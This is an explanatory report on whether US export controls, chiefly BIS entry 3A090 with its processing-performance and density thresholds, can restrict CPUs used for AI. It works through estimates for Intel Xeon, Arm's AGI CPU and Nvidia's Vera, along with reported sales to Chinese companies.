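# Can export controls restrict CPUs used for AI?

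## CPUs, AI accelerators and export licences

Since October 2022, US export controls on chips for China have aimed mainly at AI accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of neural networks and include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Chinese companies also buy central processing units (CPUs) for AI. These are the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and ordinary programs in every laptop, phone and server. In June 2026 Rene Haas, chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, called a ban on AI CPUs nearly impossible, according to Reuters' *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip exports*. Whether he is right depends partly on engineering and partly on what one expects a control to achieve.

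### How the two kinds of chip differ

A processor runs a program as a sequence of small steps, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, comparing the result with a third, and jumping to a different part of the program if the result is larger. Programmers call this sequence a thread. A modern CPU has many cores, each a complete processor that can run its own thread. The clock speed, measured in billions of cycles per second (gigahertz, GHz), sets the pace at which each core works.

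In ordinary software, each step often depends on the result of the one before, so CPU designers try to make each thread finish as soon as possible. They give much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to circuits that control the order of the work. GPU designers accept slower threads to get a much larger total output. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to GPU programming compares a few tens of parallel threads on a CPU with thousands on a GPU. The CPU figure is a little low for the largest server chips. The Arm AGI CPU, a server processor, has up to 136 cores, which run at up to 3.2 GHz when all of them are busy.

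Neural networks suit the GPU's design. A network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying the input by those tables and adding up the products. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a million results, each the sum of a thousand products, which takes a billion multiplications in all. Because no result depends on another, thousands of simple arithmetic units can share the work, and a CPU's speed at handling decisions in a program is of little use. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimated that running an AI application on general-purpose or older AI chips costs "tens to thousands of times more" than on newer AI chips. That range is wide, and it predates some of the changes to CPUs described below.

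CPUs and accelerators also differ in memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Accelerators usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Most CPUs use ordinary memory modules that plug into the circuit board, which are slower but allow much more capacity. Arm's AGI CPU can use up to 6 terabytes of this memory, and Notebookcheck gives its total bandwidth as 844.8 gigabytes per second. A US rule of January 2026 sets the threshold between less and more sensitive accelerators at 6,500 gigabytes per second, nearly eight times as much.

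The gap in bandwidth matters for text generation. When a dense language model (the simplest type) answers a single user, the chip has to read all the weights again for each word fragment it produces. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, a bandwidth of 844.8 gigabytes per second allows at most about ten fragments a second, and 6,500 gigabytes per second allows at most about eighty, even if the chip could do arithmetic faster.

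AI work is mainly training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running the model over huge amounts of data and adjusting them each time, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of accelerators. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Both normally run on accelerators, with one CPU coordinating four or more of them, according to Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. But moving data between chips takes time, which users notice when they are waiting for a reply, and the code is harder to write than code that runs only on a CPU. So some cloud companies run inference on CPUs alone.

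CPUs also run the parts of an AI system other than the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running programs and using other software. When an agent writes and tests code, for example, the accelerator generates the code and a CPU runs the test. Reuters attributed a sharp rise in CPU demand in the first half of 2026 largely to agents.

### General-purpose as a matter of degree

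The division of labour between CPUs and GPUs has changed over time. GPUs began as hardware for three-dimensional graphics and could do little else. By 2003 programmers could run their own code in some stages of the graphics process. *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, a textbook appendix, describes how Nvidia's GeForce 8 series then used one array of identical programmable processors for geometry, vertex and pixel work. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs for any kind of computation. Companies and scientists now use them for databases and fluid dynamics as well as AI. The chips at the centre of US export controls are thus fairly general-purpose themselves.

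CPUs have moved in the other direction. Designers first added vector units, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Each core of Arm's AGI CPU has two 128-bit vector units, each of which can handle sixteen eight-bit numbers at a time. Matrix units go further and multiply blocks of numbers, the main operation in a neural network. Intel's matrix unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), is in each core of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server CPUs and of the Xeon 6 models built from what it calls P-cores. AMX consists of eight registers, each holding up to 1,024 eight-bit numbers, and a circuit that multiplies their contents. Intel advertises AMX for training as well as inference, though it calls inference the most prominent AI use of a CPU. Feldgoise and Dohmen knew of CPUs being used for inference but, as far as they could tell, hardly ever for training.

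A matrix unit takes up chip area that a designer could use for something else, which limits how closely a CPU can imitate an accelerator. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) puts AMX at 12% of the area of the CPU, counting its nearest caches. AMD and Intel, which make the x86 processors found in most PCs and many servers, have agreed on a smaller common design, the AI Compute Extensions (ACE), which should add only about 3%. xpu.pub expects a modest gain in speed, because software has to move the results out of the matrix registers one row at a time. Arm and IBM let several cores share one larger matrix unit, which xpu.pub considers the better solution.

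For export controls, which processors contain these matrix units may matter more than how fast the units are. Intel reserved AMX for Xeon server chips, whereas ACE is meant for processors from servers down to notebooks, according to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*. A rule that defined an AI chip as any chip with a matrix unit would therefore cover ordinary laptops within a few years. CSET's working definition of an AI chip already includes CPUs that speed up training or inference. Regulators cannot rely on a product's name and have to set a threshold instead.

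### What an export control does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US government to list sensitive items and require a licence to export them, so "ban" is a loose word for these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It can change them quickly because the Act lets it issue a final rule without consulting the public first.

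An exporter has to establish whether the regulations cover the item, and then where it falls on the control list. The entry for advanced computing chips, 3A090, sorts them mainly by a formula for computing power. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on that classification, the destination, the buyer and sometimes the intended use. An advanced chip also needs a licence if it goes to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere (Holland & Knight, 2026).

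A sale that needs a licence can still go ahead. BIS and other agencies judge each application under a published policy, which can matter more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses this and is close to a ban in practice. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. In its revised chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) applied a presumption of denial to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval to most other buyers that needed a licence.

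A chip's licence review policy can change without any change to the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule with the bandwidth threshold, allowed case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker accelerators shipped from the United States to China. The seller must show, among other things, that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because a presumption of denial discourages some companies from applying and so stops some sales without any official review.

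Two other controls depend less on a chip's performance. Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, often for any item under the regulations, including ordinary ones. An end-use control requires a licence because of how the buyer will use the item. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a recent example, in force since 19 November 2026. Sellers of listed chips anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around shipment limits by renting chips in third countries. Because the rule combines an end-use control with a list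 of chips, it does not apply to CPUs outside the listed entries.

Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, above all by TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that manufactures other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers goods of US origin wherever they are. It also covers certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software, under what is called the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends to goods from a foreign plant if equipment essential to their production is a product of specified US technology, and the Bureau counts testing equipment as essential. Since leading foundries everywhere use American tools, a CPU designed in Britain and made in Taiwan can come under US jurisdiction even if it never enters the United States.

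The direct product rule does not cover every such chip, because each version applies only to particular products, destinations or buyers. BIS tied one version to the Entity List, at first to cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei, and in 2022 extended it to Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. A separate version covers advanced computing chips, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept that version's worldwide scope in the November 2026 rule. BIS therefore has the power to restrict foreign-made CPUs, but would have to decide which ones to specify.

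### What would count as a meaningful restriction

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the purpose of the chip controls in 2023, writing that China sought advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Development corresponds roughly to training and deployment to inference, so a CPU useful only for inference still falls within that concern. That stated purpose doesn't specify how much a control has to achieve, and people who disagree about whether controls "work" often apply different standards.

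The strictest standard is denial, which means the buyer cannot obtain a certain capability at all. A control meets this standard only if no source remains, including smugglers, rented data centres and domestic manufacturers. For a purpose that needs only a handful of chips, a single leak is enough to defeat the control.

A control can also aim to delay when a buyer reaches a given capability. In 2023, BIS rejected the idea of a six-month grace period for the first chip controls, saying that Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile components and acquire manufacturing equipment. It is hard to measure how many months or years a control adds, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The effect may also fade. Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that controls on CPUs could send more revenue to Chinese designers such as Loongson and HiSilicon and speed up their work.

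Limiting the quantity of chips a buyer gets is a less demanding goal than denying them entirely, since the buyer may have some and only the total matters. The January 2026 rule explicitly limits a seller's shipments of a given accelerator to China to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. One can test such a control by adding up the computing power the buyer gets from every source.

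Under this last standard, a CPU far too slow to replace an accelerator in training contributes almost nothing to a capability that the United States wants to deny, but it can still add to total computing capacity. CSET argues that if Chinese companies use CPUs for inference, to answer users' requests, they can free scarce accelerators for developing new models. How much this adds depends on how many CPUs they can buy and how well those CPUs run the models.

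A control on CPUs used for AI has to be judged by the harmless sales it blocks as well as the AI work it prevents, but none of these standards takes those sales into account. A ban on every processor, if the United States could enforce it, might satisfy all of the standards, but it would also cut hospitals, schools and offices off from ordinary computers. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade".

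## How US rules recognise an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) separates AI chips from other processors in entry 3A090. BIS created the entry in October 2022, along with 4A090, which covers computers containing such chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. BIS has since rewritten 3A090, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the revised entry.

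The entry starts with integrated circuits that have "one or more digital processing units", which describes almost any processor. A note gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, which includes GPUs and neural processors but not CPUs. The exporter then calculates two numbers for the chip and, unless the chip is very powerful, also considers whether it is meant for data centres.

### Total processing performance

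The first number, total processing performance (TPP), counts multiply-accumulate operations. In each of these, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip could perform in a second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. TPP is therefore usually the speed on the chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. BIS gives two examples in the entry: a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second.

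The TPP formula includes bit length because a circuit can typically handle twice as many eight-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so a raw count of operations would make a chip look twice as powerful at the shorter length. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. If a chip's TPP still differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The exporter also has to add up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

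Data sheets can also mislead because manufacturers often advertise speeds that rely on sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. TPP uses the speed without sparsity. For the H100, the accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, the advertised figure is nearly 1,980 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the figure without sparsity is about 989 trillion. Multiplying the lower figure by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

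The first version of the test multiplied bit length by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, but companies complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in 2023 and switched to multiply-accumulate operations. It also considered writing a manual for exporters of programmable chips, whose speed depends on how the customer configures them, but decided a simpler calculation would be better.

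### Performance density and the two control levels

The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip may contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that leading foundries adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older production line.

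The two numbers together place a chip in one of two control levels, each of which it can reach in two ways:

| Control level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both levels, whatever its density. Between 1,600 and 4,800, a designer can still avoid control by using more silicon to lower the chip's density, but this quickly becomes expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon to bring its density below 1.6. Standard lithography machines print dies of at most about 858 square millimetres, so the chip would need three dies of the largest size. Below a TPP of 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, so one large die is enough.

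Nvidia designed the H20, a chip of this kind, for China after the 2023 revision. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2, compared with about 19 for the H100. The H20 therefore needed no licence under the thresholds in 3A090.

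Data-centre chips at the higher level, 3A090.a, need a licence for export to China. For those at the lower level, an exporter can instead use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which allows the shipment if the exporter tells BIS beforehand and BIS does not object.

These thresholds date from October 2023, and the 2026 amendments appear to have left them unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, only moved a deadline for chip designers. The November 2026 rule changed much more, but neither BIS's summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's summary lists a change to the TPP or density thresholds.

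In November, BIS changed where the thresholds apply. The 2025 text required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any country, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. BIS formally withdrew that requirement and restored the earlier one for China and other listed groups of countries. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

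### Why BIS gave up chip-to-chip bandwidth

The original test, from October 2022, covered only chips that met two conditions, and it did not consider density. A chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Both limits are at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of 2020, which has a TPP of about 4,990 and links that carry 600 gigabytes per second.

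The condition on links made technical sense because the accelerators that train a large model constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them waiting much of the time. A fast chip with slow links can run a video game or a small model very well but is less useful for training a large one. The condition therefore excluded gaming cards from the controls without regulators having to define a gaming card.

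The link-speed test was also easy to get around, because a manufacturer can slow a chip's links without reducing its computing speed. Nvidia did this for China with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links slow down training, but engineers can recover part of the lost speed by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the transfer-rate criterion from entry 3A090. Its explanation was confusing, because it told one commenter that the revised entry kept the criterion, but the 2025 version of 3A090 contains no such limit.

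Removing the condition brought the A800 and H800 under control, since their TPP was well known to be above 4,800. But under a limit on TPP alone, manufacturers could still have sold several smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS presented density as a way to prevent such workarounds. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 19, and all four would fall under 3A090.a. The manufacturer would have to cut the design into ten pieces before the TPP of each fell below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to connect ten chips to replace a single H100.

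However, the density measure penalises efficient chips as well as those designed to avoid the controls. A small chip that uses its silicon efficiently can fall under the higher control level while a larger, more capable chip stays off the list.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

Without the condition on links, BIS needed another way to exempt consumer products. It now excludes a chip from both control levels if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

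Two Nvidia products show how much depends on the second part. The L4 is a small data-centre card that companies use for inference and video, and the RTX 4070 Ti is a gaming card. Both use the same die design, AD104, which measures about 295 square millimetres. Nvidia runs the gaming card faster and at much higher power, so its TPP is about 2,570, against about 1,940 for the L4. The gaming card's density is about 8.7 and the L4's is about 6.6. Both cards exceed the higher level's thresholds of 1,600 for TPP and 5.92 for density. The L4 falls under 3A090.a, but the RTX 4070 Ti is exempt because it is a gaming card, even though it has about a third more computing power.

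The exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the same generation, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is a 3A090.a chip even though Nvidia sells it to gamers. BIS treats it more leniently than an H100 because it qualifies for the exception that requires only advance notice.

Data-centre and gaming cards differ in ways that could justify treating them differently. Data-centre cards usually have more memory and suit densely packed servers that run day and night, while gaming cards need more room and cooling. The L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 4070 Ti has 12, so the L4 can hold a model twice as large. But 3A090 sets no limit on memory capacity or power consumption. It classifies a chip by the manufacturer's intended use, judged from its design and advertising, and a buyer may use the chip differently. Gaming cards therefore do not fall under 3A090 just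 because a Chinese company fills a server room with them, although a control on the buyer or the use could still apply.

This criterion lets BIS avoid restricting millions of consumer devices without finding a technical feature that only AI chips have. It does not protect processors that their makers sell for servers, including general-purpose server CPUs.

### How memory bandwidth entered the rules

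The first two levels of 3A090 also set no limit on how fast a chip can read its memory. A third part of the entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. It does not cover memory already in the same package as a processor, if processing is the product's main function.

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, so it is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training but a poor one for some kinds of inference. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic capacity to about 15% of the H100's, but gave it memory that delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard server version of the H100. When a dense model with 70 billion eight-bit weights (about 70 gigabytes) answers a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 48 word fragments a second and the H20 to about 57. At that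 rate the H100 uses well under 1% of its eight-bit arithmetic capacity. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so the H100's faster arithmetic becomes an advantage again. The H100 is also far ahead for training.

The US government closed the gap in April 2025 without rewriting 3A090. BIS can require a licence by writing to an individual company, and Nvidia disclosed that month that it now needed one to sell the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The Financial Times reported more exact criteria from a message that Intel had sent to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it met any of three conditions:

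- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input and output bandwidth, meaning traffic with other chips and devices, of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together

The combined limit stops a designer from avoiding the licence requirement by staying just under both of the other limits. A chip with 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 800 of input and output bandwidth would meet the first two limits, but it would still need a licence because its total is 1,800. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory limit. Letters of this kind bind only the companies that receive them, and their criteria do not appear on the control list.

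In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that uses memory bandwidth, but only to decide which chips for China qualify for case-by-case review. Such a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named two chips that meet both limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X qualifies only narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next-generation B200 is well above both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

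BIS defined bandwidth more carefully in this rule than it had defined operations in 2022. Total memory bandwidth includes bandwidth to memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches some of its memory over a link, the exporter must count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and peak power consumption, but the rule sets no maximum for any of these.

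### Capacity on paper and the program being run

All of these numbers describe the most a chip could do. For TPP, BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its documents, even if no real program reaches it. The laboratory tests that the January 2026 rule requires confirm only a chip's specifications and cannot show what the buyer will run on it.

The 3A090 test also applies to one chip at a time. An older entry, 4A003, is based on the combined performance of a whole computer. In 2023, a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which limit applied. BIS answered that the two entries cover different goods and that a computer can exceed both limits. Under 4A090, a computer is controlled if it contains even one listed chip. Another commenter asked for an exemption for computers with only one such chip. BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the chip controls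 by selling the chips inside computers.

BIS explained that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, which in its view do not include DNA sequencers or network security appliances. The entry also excludes routers and switches, even if they reach its performance thresholds. Being general-purpose is therefore a condition for control under 4A090, whereas Haas treats it as a reason why control is hardly possible.

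The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres comes closer to regulating chips by what they are doing. It applies above a total of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". Relying on the exemption requires knowing what the customer is running, which cannot be learned from a data sheet. The exemption applies only to this end-use control, so an H100 used to recommend videos is still classified as 3A090.a.

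## Which CPUs cross the thresholds

The TPP formula is the same for every kind of processor, so a CPU that can multiply enough small numbers per second falls under 3A090. In August 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET found that some CPUs already fell under it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024) reported that they had called on BIS to say whether it meant to control these CPUs.

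### CSET's count

CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products, giving priority to those with a TPP of at least 1,600, the minimum for either control level. Seventeen of the CPUs on its list appeared to need some form of permission for export to China. Thirteen were Intel Xeon server processors at the lower control level, which qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. The other four, Tesla's D1 and three versions of a processor called Prodigy, appeared to need a full licence.

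Those four mattered little in practice. Prodigy came from Tachyum, a start-up that had delayed it repeatedly. Tesla built the D1 to train its driving software on its own supercomputer and did not sell it to others. The D1 consists of several hundred small general-purpose cores with matrix units, so one could just as well call it an accelerator. The Xeons, however, were ordinary products that companies everywhere used in their servers.

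CSET worked from data sheets and news articles, and it could not calculate the performance density of some chips because it could not find their die area. It told exporters not to use its table for compliance. Its counts are therefore informed estimates of how the rule applies, and BIS has not confirmed them.

BIS probably did not intend to control these CPUs. The examples listed in 3A090 do not include CPUs, but those in 3A991.p do. That entry covers a much wider range of slower chips for anti-terrorism purposes and ordinarily requires no licence for a civilian buyer in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised both entries, so BIS could have made the lists match. CSET inferred that BIS either did not want CPUs in 3A090 or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years. The inference is reasonable, but it gives an exporter little protection because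 the list in 3A090 is not exhaustive.

BIS does not appear to have settled the matter since. In June 2026, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers applies to 3A090.a chips and to all advanced computing items that contain them, including those classified under the encryption entries. Modern CPUs have encryption circuits, so a CPU above the thresholds might otherwise have avoided the guidance by being classified under those entries. But the answer doesn't distinguish CPUs from other chips, and the BIS summary of the November 2026 rule refers only to "advanced semiconductors".

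### Two Xeons and the choice of clock

Accelerator makers advertise trillions of operations per second, but CPU makers rarely do. CSET therefore had to calculate most of its figures from the parts of each chip:

TPP = operations per core per cycle × cores × clock speed in GHz × bit length ÷ 1,000

The factor of 2 in the official formula is missing here because the operations per cycle already count each multiplication and each addition separately.

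For Xeons with the AMX matrix unit, Intel's *Performance Index* (2026) gives 2,048 eight-bit operations per cycle for each core, compared with 256 without AMX. Intel calls these "multiply + accumulate operations", but it counts each multiplication and each addition separately. If it counted the two together as one operation, the TPP would be twice as high. The count can be checked against the figure for a core without AMX, which normally has two 512-bit vector units. Each unit can multiply 64 pairs of eight-bit numbers per cycle and add up the products. Together they perform 128 multiplications and 128 additions, which matches Intel's figure of 256 only if the two are counted separately.

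Each core with AMX thus adds about 16.4 to the TPP for every gigahertz of clock speed. The result is the same for the 16-bit format that AMX supports, because the core performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) Explained*, from the hosting company phoenixNAP, lists the same rate per core for the fourth, fifth and sixth generations of Xeon, so the newer chips gain TPP only from more cores and higher clock speeds.

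Intel's *Performance Index* also lists 64 cores for the Xeon Platinum 8592+, a fifth-generation chip, and 128 for the Xeon 6980P, which Intel launched shortly after CSET's study. The clock speed is harder to choose. The base clock is the speed Intel specifies for sustained heavy work. The all-core boost is the highest speed the chip can reach with every core active, if it has enough power and cooling.

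| Processor | Clock speed | TPP | Control level | TPP without AMX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 1.9 GHz (base) | about 1,990 | none | about 250 |
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 2.9 GHz (all-core boost) | about 3,040 | 3A090.b | about 380 |
| Xeon 6980P | 2.0 GHz (base) | about 4,190 | 3A090.b | about 520 |
| Xeon 6980P | 3.2 GHz (all-core boost) | about 6,710 | 3A090.a | about 840 |

The control level of both chips depends on which clock speed is used. The 8592+ has about 1,530 square millimetres of silicon in two dies, so its density at the higher clock speed is about 2.0, enough for the lower control level. At the base clock its density is about 1.3, and it needs no licence under 3A090. The 6980P is at the lower level at its base clock if its dies total less than about 2,620 square millimetres, and published estimates put them at roughly 2,300. At the all-core boost its TPP exceeds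 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a regardless of its density.

The benchmark record *Intel Xeon 6980P Granite Rapids* lists a third candidate speed for the chip, 3.9 GHz, which it can reach when only some of its cores are busy. If all 128 cores could run matrix operations at that speed, the TPP would be about 8,180.

BIS requires the "maximum value theoretically possible", which makes the base clock hard to justify. CSET used the all-core boost where it could find one and the base clock otherwise, so its results depend partly on which clock speeds a manufacturer publishes. The all-core boost seems the best reading, since Intel does not claim that all the cores can run at 3.9 GHz together. But cores running matrix operations use more power and often slow down, so in practice a Xeon may not hold its all-core boost. CSET asked BIS to set a standard for CPUs.

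Intel's published export figures do not show whether its processors cross the thresholds. Its compliance page, last reviewed in September 2026, lists billions of floating-point operations per second and adjusted peak performance, a measure BIS has used for computers since 2006. Adjusted peak performance counts arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, whereas AMX works on eight-bit and 16-bit numbers. A Xeon would therefore have the same adjusted peak performance with or without AMX, although its TPP would be eight times as high with AMX.

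Both Xeons are far below the TPP and memory bandwidth limits that BIS (2026) set in January, so even at the higher level, their export to China would be eligible for case-by-case review instead of facing a presumption of denial.

The thresholds would not bring ordinary laptops under control even if matrix units spread to cheap processors. By the same arithmetic, a laptop with 16 cores at 4 GHz, each with a matrix unit as fast as Intel's, would have a TPP of about 1,050, below the minimum of 1,600. A faster laptop would still be exempt if its TPP were below 4,800, because manufacturers do not design or market laptops for data centres. The exemption would also cover a workstation CPU below that limit, even if it had the same silicon as a controlled server chip.

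### Vera and the AGI CPU

Arm's AGI CPU and Nvidia's Vera server CPU, which the companies sell specifically for AI, mainly for agents, appear to be below the thresholds. Neither company appears to have published its chip's TPP, so the figures that follow are estimates.

If each core of Arm's chip has two 128-bit vector units, it can perform 64 eight-bit operations per cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. For 136 cores at 3.2 GHz, that gives a TPP of about 220. Arm also has instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers in the vector units, which could double this to about 450. AsiaAI.FYI's *Arm's AGI CPU* (2026) identifies the cores as Arm's Neoverse V3 design, which can have more than two vector units. But even four times the lower estimate would be only about 890.

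The Xeon 6980P has slightly fewer cores and the same all-core clock speed, but its TPP is seven to thirty times these estimates because each core has a large matrix unit. The Xeon may therefore need a licence under 3A090, even though companies buy it for databases and websites, while the chip with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in its name seems not to need one.

NVIDIA (2026) lists 88 Nvidia-designed Olympus cores for Vera but does not give their clock speed or operations per cycle. Elsewhere, Nvidia has said that each core has six 128-bit vector units, which would allow 192 eight-bit operations per cycle. At an assumed 3.5 GHz, Vera would have a TPP of about 470, or about 950 with instructions that multiply small blocks. To reach 1,600 at that clock speed, each core would have to perform about 650 operations per cycle. That would be possible with a separate matrix unit, but Nvidia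 has not announced one for Vera.

According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Vera CPU is its side door back into China*, it was nevertheless unclear in June 2026 whether Nvidia would need a licence for a CPU as advanced as Vera. The article gave no reason for the doubt except that the controls mainly target high-end GPUs. Two other possible reasons are that BIS has said nothing about CPUs and that nobody outside Nvidia can calculate Vera's exact TPP without the missing specifications.

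Vera's bandwidth may be a stronger reason. Its memory delivers up to 1,200 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 1,400 that Intel told its Chinese customers about in April 2025. But its link to Nvidia's GPUs carries up to 1,800, above the limit of 1,100 for input and output, and the total of 3,000 exceeds the combined limit of 1,700. The link is also twice as fast as the H20's connection to other GPUs, and the licence requirement imposed on Nvidia covers any chip that matches the H20's link speed.

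A limit on bandwidth could cover a CPU that does far too little arithmetic to reach the TPP thresholds, but this does not establish that Vera needs a licence. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) names Intel's Gaudi accelerators as the kind of product affected, and The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* refers to artificial intelligence processors. Neither mentions Xeons or other CPUs. It is also not public whether BIS would count a link meant for GPUs when Nvidia sells Vera without a GPU.

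TSMC makes the AGI CPU with a three-nanometre process, so a low TPP may not be enough by itself to clear the chip for shipment. Morrison Foerster explain that foundries must presume certain advanced logic chips to be 3A090.a chips unless they can show otherwise, and that the November 2026 rule leaves designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Arm and Nvidia can document what their chips do, however, so the presumption is a bigger obstacle for designers that a foundry does not know.

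### Sales to Chinese companies

When Nvidia announced full production of its Vera CPU on 31 May 2026, it named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the companies planning to use the chip. Twelve days later, Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Chinese customers they could order Vera and might receive it as early as August. One large Chinese cloud company planned to order more than 300 servers with two Vera chips each and test them before deciding whether to buy more. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia declined to comment.

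The planned order was small. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of one Vera chip at well over $20,000 before bulk discounts. At $20,000 each, 600 chips would bring in $12 million, while Nvidia expected $20 billion from Vera by the end of its financial year in January 2027. Reuters' sources also named obstacles unrelated to US law, such as software compatibility and the work of moving programs built around Chinese AI chips.

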